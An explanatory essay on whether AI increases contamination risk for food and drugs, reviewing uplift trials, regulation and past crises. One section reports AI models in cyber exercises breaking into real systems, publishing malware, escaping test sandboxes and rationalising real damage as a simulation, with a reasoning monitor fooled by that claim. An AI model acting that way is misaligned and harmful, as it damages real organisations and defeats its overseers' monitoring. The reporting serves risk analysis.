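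There is good evidence that AI makes the necessary knowledge easier to acquire, at least for work done on a computer. The evidence on practical skill is mixed, and early signs suggest that automation could reduce an attacker's need for their own laboratory. There is hardly any evidence on access and discovery, although past attackers seem to have lacked access at least as often as knowledge.

### Knowledge

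The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that general-purpose AI systems can give detailed information relevant to making chemical and biological weapons. More than 100 experts contributed to the report. On many tests of the knowledge behind biological weapons, these systems match or beat human experts. One 2025 model did better than 94% of specialists at diagnosing problems with laboratory work on viruses. Such information was already on the internet, but AI can find it faster and adapt it to the user's circumstances.

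They are much less sure how much this raises the real risk. One AI company found that its models gave substantial help with harmless tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that soon went out of date.

Most of this evidence comes from uplift studies, in which some people get AI and others get only the internet. One of the most thorough, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of very difficult biology questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI could use several leading models from mid-2025.

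AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong, and the AI models often did better on their own.

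AI made no clear difference in one set of tasks where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants had to read the paper rather than search for information, although some missing instructions and refusals by the AI models also affected the result. If they are right, AI helps novices partly by helping them find the right source. That would be less useful to someone who already works with the product and knows how it is made.

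An AI system may also refuse to help. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Refusals were much more common in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of seven AI agents, which are AI systems that can use software and carry out several steps by themselves. The most advanced commercial models often refused questions about risky subjects. The two studies used different tasks, so the agents may have refused more often because their safeguards were stronger or just because the questions were more sensitive.

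Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could operate specialist biology software that normally requires an expert. Many agents scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable program for a simple purpose. All did worse when the question described a realistic research problem, even after allowing for refusals. The agents could often run the two programs they were given, but most did so unreliably, and many of the failures came from mishandling data rather than from ignorance of biology. Giving them more biological detail did not consistently help.

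A more recent trial is harder to interpret. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which the AI company gave novices five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Each person used either Reflection's new model or a rival one, and the company checked the plans for 14 necessary elements. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial compared the two models with each other, so it provides little evidence about how either compares with the internet alone. It also had few participants, and one extreme result had a large effect.

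### From advice to practice

All of these tests took place on computers or on paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The usual explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain from practice and find hard to put into words. For example, someone who has never made bread would not know how to follow an instruction to knead the dough until it feels right.

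The best evidence on this question comes from a trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus. The tasks used a harmless stand-in. About half the participants, chosen at random, could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Everyone had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the techniques.

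Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, AI could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks, including the easier ones, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped.

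AI did seem to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with AI reached the step. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI thought AI was less helpful at the end than in the second week.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that bad advice explained part of the failure in the trial, which some people had taken as proof that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. It drew on the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. For one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but according to the notebooks, only 29 had taken a workable plan into the laboratory. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was about 41%,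 rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56.

Sixty people in the AI group got far enough to request materials for that task. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants and cope better with badly written questions, so the same trial might find a larger benefit today.

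Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already argued that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry and built a bomb. They also argue that most of what a technical project requires can be put into words, and that an AI model can therefore describe it. When they questioned three models from 2024, the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult task in virology. This shows that the guidance was available, but not that novices could act on it, which is the harder question Hong and colleagues tested.

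Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a group that studies biological threats, write in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" also covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a supervisor or weeks without one, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and years to learn to diagnose a problem that nobody has written about. They argue that someone could do harm with the basic skills alone.

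The laboratory trial partly supports them. About 62% of the 153 participants mastered one of the basic techniques, but only nine completed the whole core sequence. Participants had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and a determined person could spend much longer. Still, a novice who can learn each skill separately may well fail at a project that needs all of them.

Laboratory skill may also matter less for contamination than for biological weapons. The traders who sold toxic oil in Spain needed an oil business with customers rather than scientific skill, and a chatbot could not have given them that business.

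### Materials and equipment

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the chemical weapons watchdog, explains that making highly toxic chemicals has always required long practical experience, as well as ingredients, specialist equipment and suppliers. AI tools can now propose new molecules, suggest ways of making them and predict whether a reaction will work, but they do not supply the ingredients or equipment. The group concluded that these tools could reduce the expertise and time someone needs to plan such work.

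The most famous example is still an experiment from 2022. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* recounts how researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program and in six hours got 40,000 molecules that were predicted to be toxic. Someone would still have had to make a molecule, show that it worked as predicted and deliver it to people.

Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for equipment and practical skill. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, and the provider's robots do the physical work. In a self-driving laboratory, AI also decides which experiment to do next. The OPCW group found these systems mostly in advanced research but expects them to spread as companies sell more standardised versions. It cites a count of 15 organisations running cloud laboratories.

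The working group is concerned that such services could let people with little training do work that once took an expert. But the owner of the laboratory can check who the customer is, review their requests and keep a record of them. The group notes that the OPCW can encourage such checks by working with providers. Research laboratories also normally make small samples, whereas a contaminant has to remain harmful after being diluted across a factory's whole output.

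AI is not yet reliable at running laboratory equipment. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a set of biology tasks for AI agents, reports that a laboratory robot joined pieces of DNA using instructions written by an older OpenAI model. But *LabApprentice* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, cites a test in an automated chemistry laboratory in which experts judged only 24.9% of 607 AI-generated procedures workable.

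A 75% failure rate gives only modest protection if the person can easily try again. With four independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is about 68%. The person would also have to recognise which one had worked, which may take expertise they lack.

These results may already understate what the best systems can do. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many standard biology questions no longer measure progress, and that recent gains have come mainly on the hardest ones. Companies have begun to give their models more practical tests, but these may still involve no physical work. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6.2, one of the most capable models available, includes a laboratory automation test that took place entirely in simulation (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

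According to Bengio and colleagues, other experts think the remaining physical barriers are substantial because it is hard to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complicated procedures. MIT Technology Review likewise reports that many scientists consider the existing precautions against biological weapons sufficient. This view is compatible with Brent and McKelvey's, because practical skill may be a weaker barrier than people used to think while the shortage of suitable materials remains a strong one.

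### Access to the product

None of these studies tested whether AI helps anyone get access to a product. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a stocked laboratory, and participants in the other studies could do their tasks at a desk.

AI advice is of limited use in getting access to the product, because access mostly depends on a person's job, business or reputation. The heparin sellers were already part of the supply chain. An outsider with perfect technical knowledge would still lack access, unless an AI system could reach the product through a factory's computers, which is a different threat from a chatbot that answers questions.

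An example with invented figures shows how much access limits the effect of better knowledge. Suppose that 1,000 people want to cause mass harm, that 1 in 100 of them has access to a suitable product, and that 1 in 100 has the necessary knowledge and skill. If access and skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If AI made the skill 1.4 times as common, that number would rise to 0.14. If AI gave everyone the skill, it would rise to 10, and the other 990 people would still lack access.

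The increase from 0.1 to 0.14 in the example hardly matters, but an increase to 10 would be very serious. Which is more realistic depends on how good AI becomes at teaching practical skills and whether contamination requires much skill.

Professional forecasters and other experts also expect AI to increase the overall risk by a smaller factor than it increases novices' success in the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a future version of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the chance of people causing a disease outbreak would be twice as high. The link might be even weaker for contamination, because a poisoner has to reach far more of the victims directly than someone who starts an epidemic.

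If AI makes knowledge common while access stays scarce, people who already have access are the greatest concern. This supports the US rule requiring food companies to plan for an attacker on their own staff. It may also make fraud a more immediate concern than terrorism, because fraudsters far outnumber terrorists and often already work in the business. But there is no direct evidence on whether AI has made either group more dangerous.

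### Avoiding discovery

There is also no published test of whether AI helps people avoid discovery, and publishing a detailed one would be unwise. AI can explain in general terms how a regulatory system works, as a textbook can. It is less likely to have information about how a particular company protects its product, because companies have good reason to keep their defence plans private. AI also cannot remove the conflict between doing serious harm and staying hidden.

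Investigators can use AI too. Chemists usually identify a substance by measuring its spectrum, a pattern that serves as a fingerprint, and looking for a match in a reference library. If the library has no match, they may be unable to identify the substance. The OPCW working group describes AI models that can predict the spectra of millions of molecules that nobody has measured. Other models use an unknown substance's spectrum to propose its structure.

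Such tools might have identified the adulterant in heparin sooner, although the first recall did not depend on identifying it. The main benefit would be finding other contaminated products and working out how to treat the patients.

AI could also help regulators judge whether an unfamiliar impurity is dangerous. The working group cites software that predicted the results of nine kinds of toxicity test with an average accuracy of 87%. When laboratories repeated the animal tests, they got the same result 81% of the time. Such software can quickly pick out the impurities that most need laboratory testing, but regulators could miss a dangerous impurity if the software wrongly predicts that it is safe.

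Using AI may leave evidence. The OPCW group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in digital records, for example as repeated requests to chemical design software that have no legitimate purpose. It recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of warning signs for governments. A plotter who asks an AI system for help could sometimes be easier to catch than one who learns from a library book, which leaves no such record. That depends on how well AI companies look for suspicious requests and how quickly they report them.

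### Why the tests do not cover contamination

Law and ethics explain part of the gap. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to poison a real product, and Bengio and colleagues note that even studying AI assistance with weapons can risk breaking national laws or international treaties, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as making an ordinary medicine or growing safe bacteria. Governments and companies also keep some results secret. A realistic test of contamination would have to include a factory's defences, and no company would want to publish the weaknesses it found.

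Another reason is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have done less to evaluate chemical risks than biological ones. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a commentary on AI safety testing, criticizes developers for often treating the two as a single category and using biological tests as the warning signal for both. It accepts that they had a sensible reason to do this, since a disease can spread by itself and might kill more people.

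Chemical and biological weapons need different materials, equipment and suppliers. A model could become much better at chemistry without a biology test detecting it. The commentary attributes this complaint partly to the OPCW, but the outside criticism it cites dates from November 2025, four months before the working group reported. The complaint is still reasonable, and Bengio and colleagues provide better support for it.

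Several chemical tests for AI measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it, according to the commentary. None of them measures whether AI could help an investigator spot a chemical weapons programme in public records, which is the most important omission according to the commentary. The tests also leave out most of what makes contamination difficult, such as whether the model's user could get near a product.

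Biological tests are an even more distant substitute. Participants in the laboratory trial had to produce something that in real life could multiply, so a small amount might be enough. A chemical contaminant does not multiply, so the same improvement in knowledge should help a poisoner less if they cannot get large quantities into a product. But some forms of contamination need much less scientific skill than making a virus, and a novice who failed in the laboratory trial might succeed at those.

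Someone who helped run the laboratory trial warns, in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, that such trials could either overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world. Unlike a criminal, the participants had free equipment and no fear of arrest. But they had a fixed timetable and little personal stake in succeeding, and they used models that are now well over a year old.

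The same article calls for researchers to start designing trials with experts, who might gain more from AI than novices because they can recognise a wrong answer. For contamination, the most informative volunteers would be people who already work in food or medicine production, since they have access that novices lack. None of the trials discussed here set out to recruit such workers.

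## Could an AI system corrupt production itself?

A company that lets an AI system run equipment in a food or drug factory gives it some of the access that an employee has and an outside poisoner lacks. The system could then contaminate a product through a fault, or in pursuit of some aim of its own, with no human poisoner involved. The harm it could do depends first on whether it advises people, monitors production or controls the machinery.

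### Advice, monitoring and control

Much of the AI in food production gives advice. On farms it can predict the weather and diagnose plant diseases. Food companies use it to forecast demand, help decide which sites to inspect first and guide recalls, according to Norton and Sachs in *Malevolent, Misaligned, and Misused*. People can reject bad advice, but they may stop checking after the system has been right many times.

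Other systems only monitor production. They examine camera images of products on the line, look for unusual sensor readings and predict when a machine will need repair. They can't put anything into a product, but they can fail to report a contaminant that is already there.

Direct control carries more risk, because an error changes the product unless something else catches it. Norton and Sachs say that AI controllers in food plants adjust cooking, cooling and cleaning during production. On farms, algorithms can control irrigation and the machines that apply fertiliser or pesticide, as D'Agostino (2022) described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

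It is unclear how much control companies have given AI systems. Asaf Tzachor, who led a study of AI in farming, told D'Agostino that no cyberattack on the food industry had been catastrophic, perhaps because "we have not yet delegated a great deal of autonomy to machines". He said this more than four years ago, so it is weak evidence about farms today. For medicines, European Pharmaceutical Review cites a survey in which 65% of respondents planned to invest within a year in AI that predicts when repairs are needed, and 61% in AI that lets staff question a system in ordinary language. Neither use would let an AI system change a medicine's recipe.

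### What regulators require in drug factories

European regulators have proposed that drug manufacturers should not use some kinds of AI for critical tasks, such as those that affect patient safety. RAPS's *European Commission proposes on updated GMP guidelines for AI* reported that the Commission opened a consultation in July 2025 on Annex 22, a draft AI annex to its guide to good manufacturing practice. For these tasks, the draft rules out models that keep learning while in use and models that may answer the same question differently each time. The second group includes the large language models behind chatbots.

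Companies could still use language models for less critical work. For critical tasks, they could use a fixed model, such as one trained to recognise cracked vials. They would have to define its purpose, test it on suitable data, monitor its performance, control any changes and have people oversee it. According to GMP Publishing, a companion annex on computers in general would strengthen the rules on overseeing software suppliers and on audit trails, which record who changed what and when.

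The rules on language models may become looser. Many respondents to the consultation wanted regulators to judge each use by its risk instead of banning a type of technology. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the rules and held a workshop on possible safeguards in the summer of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. The text was still a draft in October, according to *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Scilife, which sells quality-management software to drug companies, says the agency aims to give the Commission a final version by the end of the year. In the meantime, drug makers that use AI must obey existing EU manufacturing law.

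American rules mostly treat AI like other computers. The FDA's main manufacturing rule lets companies automate production but requires them to check the equipment regularly, limit who can change production records, and verify the computers' inputs and outputs. The quality control unit still has to approve each batch.

The FDA also published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, including decisions about their quality. The agency asks companies to consider how much a decision depends on the AI model and how serious a mistake would be. In one example, an AI system uses a camera to check whether vials contain enough medicine. The factory also measures the contents of some vials from each batch by another method, so the decision about quality depends less on the AI.

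That example suggests that the risk depends less on the type of AI than on whether something independent checks its work. Even a simple fixed model could be dangerous without such a check, and a language model that suggests changes to a process may be fairly safe if an unrelated test can stop a bad batch.

### Why access to software is not control of a product

If a factory's AI system malfunctioned, or someone took it over, it could use only the ingredients and machines it already controls. A program that runs an oven can set the wrong temperature, but it can't add a substance that isn't in the building. Somebody would have to buy the substance, deliver it and load it into the equipment. Without that help, most of what the software could do would resemble ordinary production faults, which factories already look for.

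People may also notice a wrong setting and correct it before it does harm. In February 2021, an operator at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for a treatment chemical jump far above normal and quickly reset it, and nobody was harmed. Officials said the water would have taken more than a day to reach homes and that other sensors would have raised an alarm first. They blamed a hacker, but the FBI could not confirm this, and a former city manager later said an employee had probably made a mistake.

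Many plants also have safety equipment that works without the main software. For example, a relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of the computer's instructions. Such equipment mostly protects workers and machinery, so it would do little to keep an impurity out of a medicine. Laboratory tests matter more for that because they examine the product itself rather than the software's records.

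Cyberattacks on food companies have so far tended to stop production. In 2021 criminals crippled JBS meat plants that produce nearly a quarter of American beef, and the company paid them $11 million. D'Agostino reports about 50 attacks on food manufacturers, processors and packagers over two years. But the criminals wanted ransoms and had no reason to poison anyone, so these attacks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to contaminate food through a computer.

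The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, discovered in 2010, is better evidence of what capable attackers can do. The software damaged uranium-enrichment equipment while showing the operators normal readings, so the monitoring failed along with the equipment. But the attackers, believed by most experts to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of one particular site. They were also trying to break machines, which is easier than making a product that looks normal, passes its tests and harms the people who use it.

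### When the safeguards share the same AI

AI could make this kind of joint failure more common, even without an attacker. A company might use one AI model to run production, interpret test results, write the batch records and summarise them for the person who approves the batch. The company would still have several safeguards on paper, but one mistake might get past them all.

Suppose that a production system makes a dangerous mistake in 1 batch in 1,000, and that a quality check and a review of the records each miss 1 in 100 of these mistakes. If the failures are unrelated, 1 batch in 10 million will reach patients with the mistake. Suppose instead that the same model does all three jobs, and that one in ten of its production mistakes comes from a misunderstanding that also affects its checking. Both checks will miss those mistakes, so about 1 batch in 10,000 will get through, a thousand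 times as many.

Another check by the same model would hardly reduce this figure because, as with drug tests, safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. An independent laboratory test that missed 1 in 100 would reduce the figure to 1 in a million.

Companies may not know that their safeguards are related, since two products with different names could use the same underlying model. Norton and Sachs point out that many suppliers of food safety software keep its workings confidential, which makes it hard for regulators, auditors and even a company's own safety managers to predict how it might fail.

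A shared model could also spread a problem between companies. Norton and Sachs warn that a weakness in a widely used platform could affect many firms and regions at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. A fault that left factories running but made their products slightly dangerous would be harder to notice than those crashes.

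The strongest argument that AI could change the scale of contamination is that shared software could make many factories go wrong at the same time. But those factories would still have different ingredients, equipment and recipes, so the same software error might ruin food in one plant, stop production in another and make no difference in a third. A fault that produced something deadly in all of them would be much more unusual.

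Patients and doctors are also outside the factory's computer system. Even if every internal check failed, people with sudden organ failure would still go to hospital. Shared AI is therefore more worrying when the harm is slow or subtle, particularly if health agencies come to rely on the same model to detect it.

### What AI systems have done to real computers

An AI system that did not already run a factory's equipment would have to break in or help somebody else do so. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which RAND researchers tested how much AI helps human attackers. They gave 157 people a series of cybersecurity challenges and let half of them use AI.

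Most of the differences between the groups in completing whole attacks were small enough to be due to chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. AI helped the novices most with the first questions, perhaps because it gave them enough basic knowledge and motivation to continue.

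A trial of this size could easily miss a useful amount of help from AI. If half the people without AI could complete a task, AI would have to raise that share by about 22 percentage points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial ended in January 2026 and used models from 2025, which refused at least one request from half of the people who had AI. It did not test whether anyone could take control of a factory.

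More recent models have broken into real organisations' computers without a person directing each step. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, assessed four such incidents. They happened during security exercises in which the models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

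In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malware in a public collection of code that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

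Another model did stop its attack when it recognised that its target was real. That may have been chance, because it continued in most reruns from the same point.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty set-up. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by interpreting evidence in ways that justified their actions and pursuing the task recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide anything or had any goal beyond the exercise. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

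Other developers and testers have had similar problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). CNN and The Indian Express later reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their own models had broken into real companies during tests.

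These incidents show that AI systems can reach computers that nobody meant them to touch, and that a model may disregard signs that it is doing real damage. They show much less about whether an AI system could tamper with production in a factory. The testers had told the models to carry out cyberattacks and had switched off the usual safeguards. The break-ins that Anthropic describes involved accounts, software and data, not industrial machinery, and no model had to get a contaminant past laboratory tests.

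The models in these hacking exercises were trying to finish their assigned task, and the harm was a side effect, so the exercises are also not evidence that any AI system wants to poison people. A system that was equally reckless in a factory would more likely keep production going despite signs of contamination than poison the product deliberately, though this is only an inference from the exercises.

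A check that relies on an AI system's own account can repeat the system's mistakes. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. Other automated safeguards would have blocked the attack, so AI oversight can still be useful. In a factory, a reviewer who reads only the records that an AI system has written would face a similar risk.

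In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

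The METR review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Both documents cover catastrophes in general and don't estimate the risk of contamination. Still, if the risk is low mainly because the models have limited ability, it could rise as they improve, unless safeguards and training improve too.

### Harm that nobody intended

A company might tell an AI system to cut costs while keeping every measured property of a product within its limits. The system could then save money by worsening a property that nobody measures. People made this mistake without AI when they changed valsartan production to make it more efficient and left undetected nitrosamines in the drug.

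Suppose an AI system can choose among 1,000 ways of running a process. All of them pass the factory's tests, but 20 leave a harmful impurity that the tests don't measure. If the impurity is unrelated to cost, the cheapest option has a 2% chance of being harmful. But removing impurities costs money, so the harmful options may be concentrated among the cheap ones. If 5 of the 10 cheapest are harmful, the chance is about 50%. A system that is better at finding savings may therefore be more dangerous, even though it isn't trying to cause harm.

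An AI system might also change a production process much more often than people do. If each change had a 1% chance of creating an unmeasured hazard, a factory that made one change a year would have about a 10% chance of creating at least one hazard in ten years. A factory that made one change a week would have about a 41% chance in one year. The risk from frequent changes is a good reason to be cautious about models that keep learning while in use. Drug regulators already require companies to assess changes and get approval for the most important ones, which limits how quickly such a system could create hazards.

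Farms have fewer controls of this kind. Tzachor and colleagues warned that AI systems focused on crop yields may ignore pests, biodiversity and pollution. A machine could apply too much pesticide because its programmers made a mistake or its designers prioritized short-term yields. They recommend testing such systems in a controlled setting before farmers rely on them. Such trials can reveal problems early, but only if someone measures more than yield.

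Norton and Sachs recommend that a person approve every safety-critical decision by an AI system, such as releasing a batch or accepting a supplier. They also suggest comparing the system's decisions with those of an independent model or fixed rules, and investigating any disagreement. But a person who sees only the AI's summary is unlikely to notice what it left out. Another company's model may have learned the same mistakes from similar data, and fixed rules cover only problems that people foresaw when writing them.

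Measuring the product itself is the check that depends least on the AI, as long as the results go straight to the person who approves the batch. Companies can do this and still keep automated inspection. A camera system can examine every vial on a line, which a laboratory can't do with tests that destroy the vials.

Occasional laboratory tests can be enough to catch a fault that affects every batch. If an independent laboratory tests 1 in 20 batches at random, and its test can detect the fault, the chance that the fault goes unnoticed for 60 batches is about 5%. With the same testing, a fault in a single batch would be missed 95% of the time. Independent tests are particularly good at catching the repeated errors that make shared AI dangerous, as long as the laboratory also checks properties that the AI system doesn't measure.

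## Could fear and shortage do more harm than the contaminant?

Taking a contaminated product off the market can hurt people too. Patients may go without a medicine they need, foreign governments may ban a country's exports, and shoppers may avoid safe food. The people who injected poison into Israeli oranges in 1978 were counting on this kind of damage. Such indirect harm can easily cost more money than the contaminant itself. Whether it can also kill more people depends mainly on how easily people can replace the product.

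### Belgium's dioxin crisis

In January 1999 dioxins, industrial pollutants that can cause cancer, got into animal feed in Belgium. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, the contaminated feed was less than 2% of what Belgian farms used in an average week. But the feed producers involved supplied about 1,800 farms, and in late May the government stopped shops from selling any Belgian chicken or eggs.

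Within three weeks, more than 30 countries had issued warnings or restricted imports. Belgian poultry production in June was 53.5% lower than a year earlier. ElAmin (2006), in *Belgium, Netherlands meat sectors face dioxin crisis*, reports that Belgium slaughtered seven million chickens and 60,000 pigs. The government put the total cost at €465 million, about 0.2% of the country's annual economic output but about 13% of agriculture's share of it.

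Researchers estimated that the dioxin contamination would eventually cause between 44 and 8,316 deaths from cancer, and warned that even this range was very uncertain. Nobody has linked any illness to the dioxins, but such deaths would be hard to notice when spread over decades in a country of 10 million people. If the higher figure is right, the contamination did far more harm than the scare.

The scare did not leave Belgians short of food, because they could buy other foods. Production of fish and fish products in June was 24.4% higher than a year earlier.

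### Lost crops and lost harvests

The dispute over Benlate, a fungicide made by the American company DuPont, lasted much longer. DuPont withdrew one version in 1991 after growers complained that it had ruined their plants. PANNA, a group that campaigns against pesticides, describes testimony that miniature roses in Florida lost all their leaves within two days of treatment.

A plant pathologist testified that the fungicide Benlate broke down into something that acted as a weedkiller. DuPont replied that its tests had ruled out Benlate as the cause, and blamed a single contamination episode at a mixing plant. But growers kept complaining long after that episode.

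The courts did not settle the question. Down To Earth's *Fungicide liabilities* reports that an Arkansas jury held DuPont liable for $10.7 million of crop damage from contaminated fungicide. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Co. Wins Verdict in Crop Loss Suit* (1994) reports that another jury rejected the claims of five growers, although four of them had settled with the company a few hours earlier.

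DuPont spent more than $1 billion on Benlate settlements and legal fees and decided in 2001 to stop making the fungicide, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont agrees to settle fungicide lawsuits alleging birth defects for $9M*. That total includes some birth-defect claims and is a poor measure of how much Benlate damaged crops. Katel's *Billion Dollar Fungicide* reports that company officials said they had paid growers while still trying to find out what had gone wrong.

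Some growers lost their crops, but this did not cause a food shortage. A pesticide that destroyed a staple crop would be more serious, but even then the world would have reserves. Global grain stocks equal roughly 30% of a year's consumption. If a region that grows 5% of the world's grain lost its entire harvest, replacing it would use up about a sixth of those stocks. Farmers elsewhere could also plant more, and people could eat some of the grain that normally goes to animals, which is about a third of the world's total.

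Contamination would have to destroy nearly a third of the world's grain to exhaust the stocks in a year. It would have to affect several major growing regions, with different crops, climates and suppliers, before farmers noticed and stopped using the product. Farmers would have an early warning if the damage were as quick and obvious as the growers described.

A smaller loss could still cause hunger, because stocks help only if their owners sell them and buyers can afford them. China holds a large part of the world's grain and might not sell it. In 2008 the price of rice roughly tripled within a few months despite a good harvest, because exporting countries restricted sales and importers rushed to buy. Prices started to fall after Japan signalled that it might release rice from its stocks. Fear can therefore make food too expensive for poor people even when there is enough of it, and export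 bans after a contamination scare might do the same.

### When there is no easy replacement

Many infants depend on formula and cannot switch to other food. In February 2022 the American manufacturer Abbott recalled several powdered formulas and closed its largest plant, after reports that four infants had fallen ill or died. Abbott disputed that its products caused the deaths. According to the Cato Institute, the company made about 40% of the formula Americans used, and 24% of formula was out of stock before the closure.

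The shortage peaked that summer. The National Academies' *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response* (2024) gives estimates ranging from 18% to 70% for the share of formula out of stock, with rates above 90% in several states. In one survey of 178 families, 81% had changed brand or type, and most of those families reported a problem such as stomach trouble. Some parents diluted the formula, which can leave an infant without enough nutrients. The shortage affected far more infants than the four whose illnesses or deaths led to the recall, but the surveys don't show how many it seriously harmed.

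In *Challenges in Supply, Market Competition, and Regulation of Infant Formula* (2024), the National Academies conclude that the concentration of production matters most to how vulnerable a market is. The number of brands is a poor guide. If one factory made ten brands, losing it would remove all ten, but a market with only two brands could survive the loss of any one factory if ten factories made them.

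Suppose a country uses 100 truckloads of a product a month, and the factory that makes 40 of them closes. If the other factories raise their output from 60 truckloads to 66, the country is 34 short each month. A reserve of 100 truckloads would cover that gap for about three months. But if every family bought an extra two weeks' supply, 50 truckloads of the reserve would end up in the homes of people who didn't need them yet, and the rest would last only about six weeks.

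Something similar happened with formula. A fifth of the families in the survey had at least four weeks' supply at home. Larger reserves would help, but one hospital group that built up about six months' supply of some products decided that this was too expensive and disruptive to maintain.

The time it takes to replace lost supply matters as much as the size of stocks. Other companies increased production, and the government suspended tariffs and flew in formula from abroad, but US rules slowed the imports at first. Abbott's plant reopened, but a flood then shut it again.

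Medicine shortages can kill people more directly. In 2011, production problems at three manufacturers left American hospitals short of norepinephrine for about a year. The drug raises dangerously low blood pressure. ECRI's *Study* (2017) reports that among patients with septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the death rate rose from 35.9% to 39.6% when the drug was scarce. Contamination did not cause that shortage, but a large recall could have the same effect.

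If the shortage caused the whole increase, it killed about one in 27 of these patients. A shortage with the same effect on 100,000 patients would kill 3,700, making it a mass-casualty event. Ten million deaths at that rate would require 270 million patients with septic shock, far more than hospitals treat.

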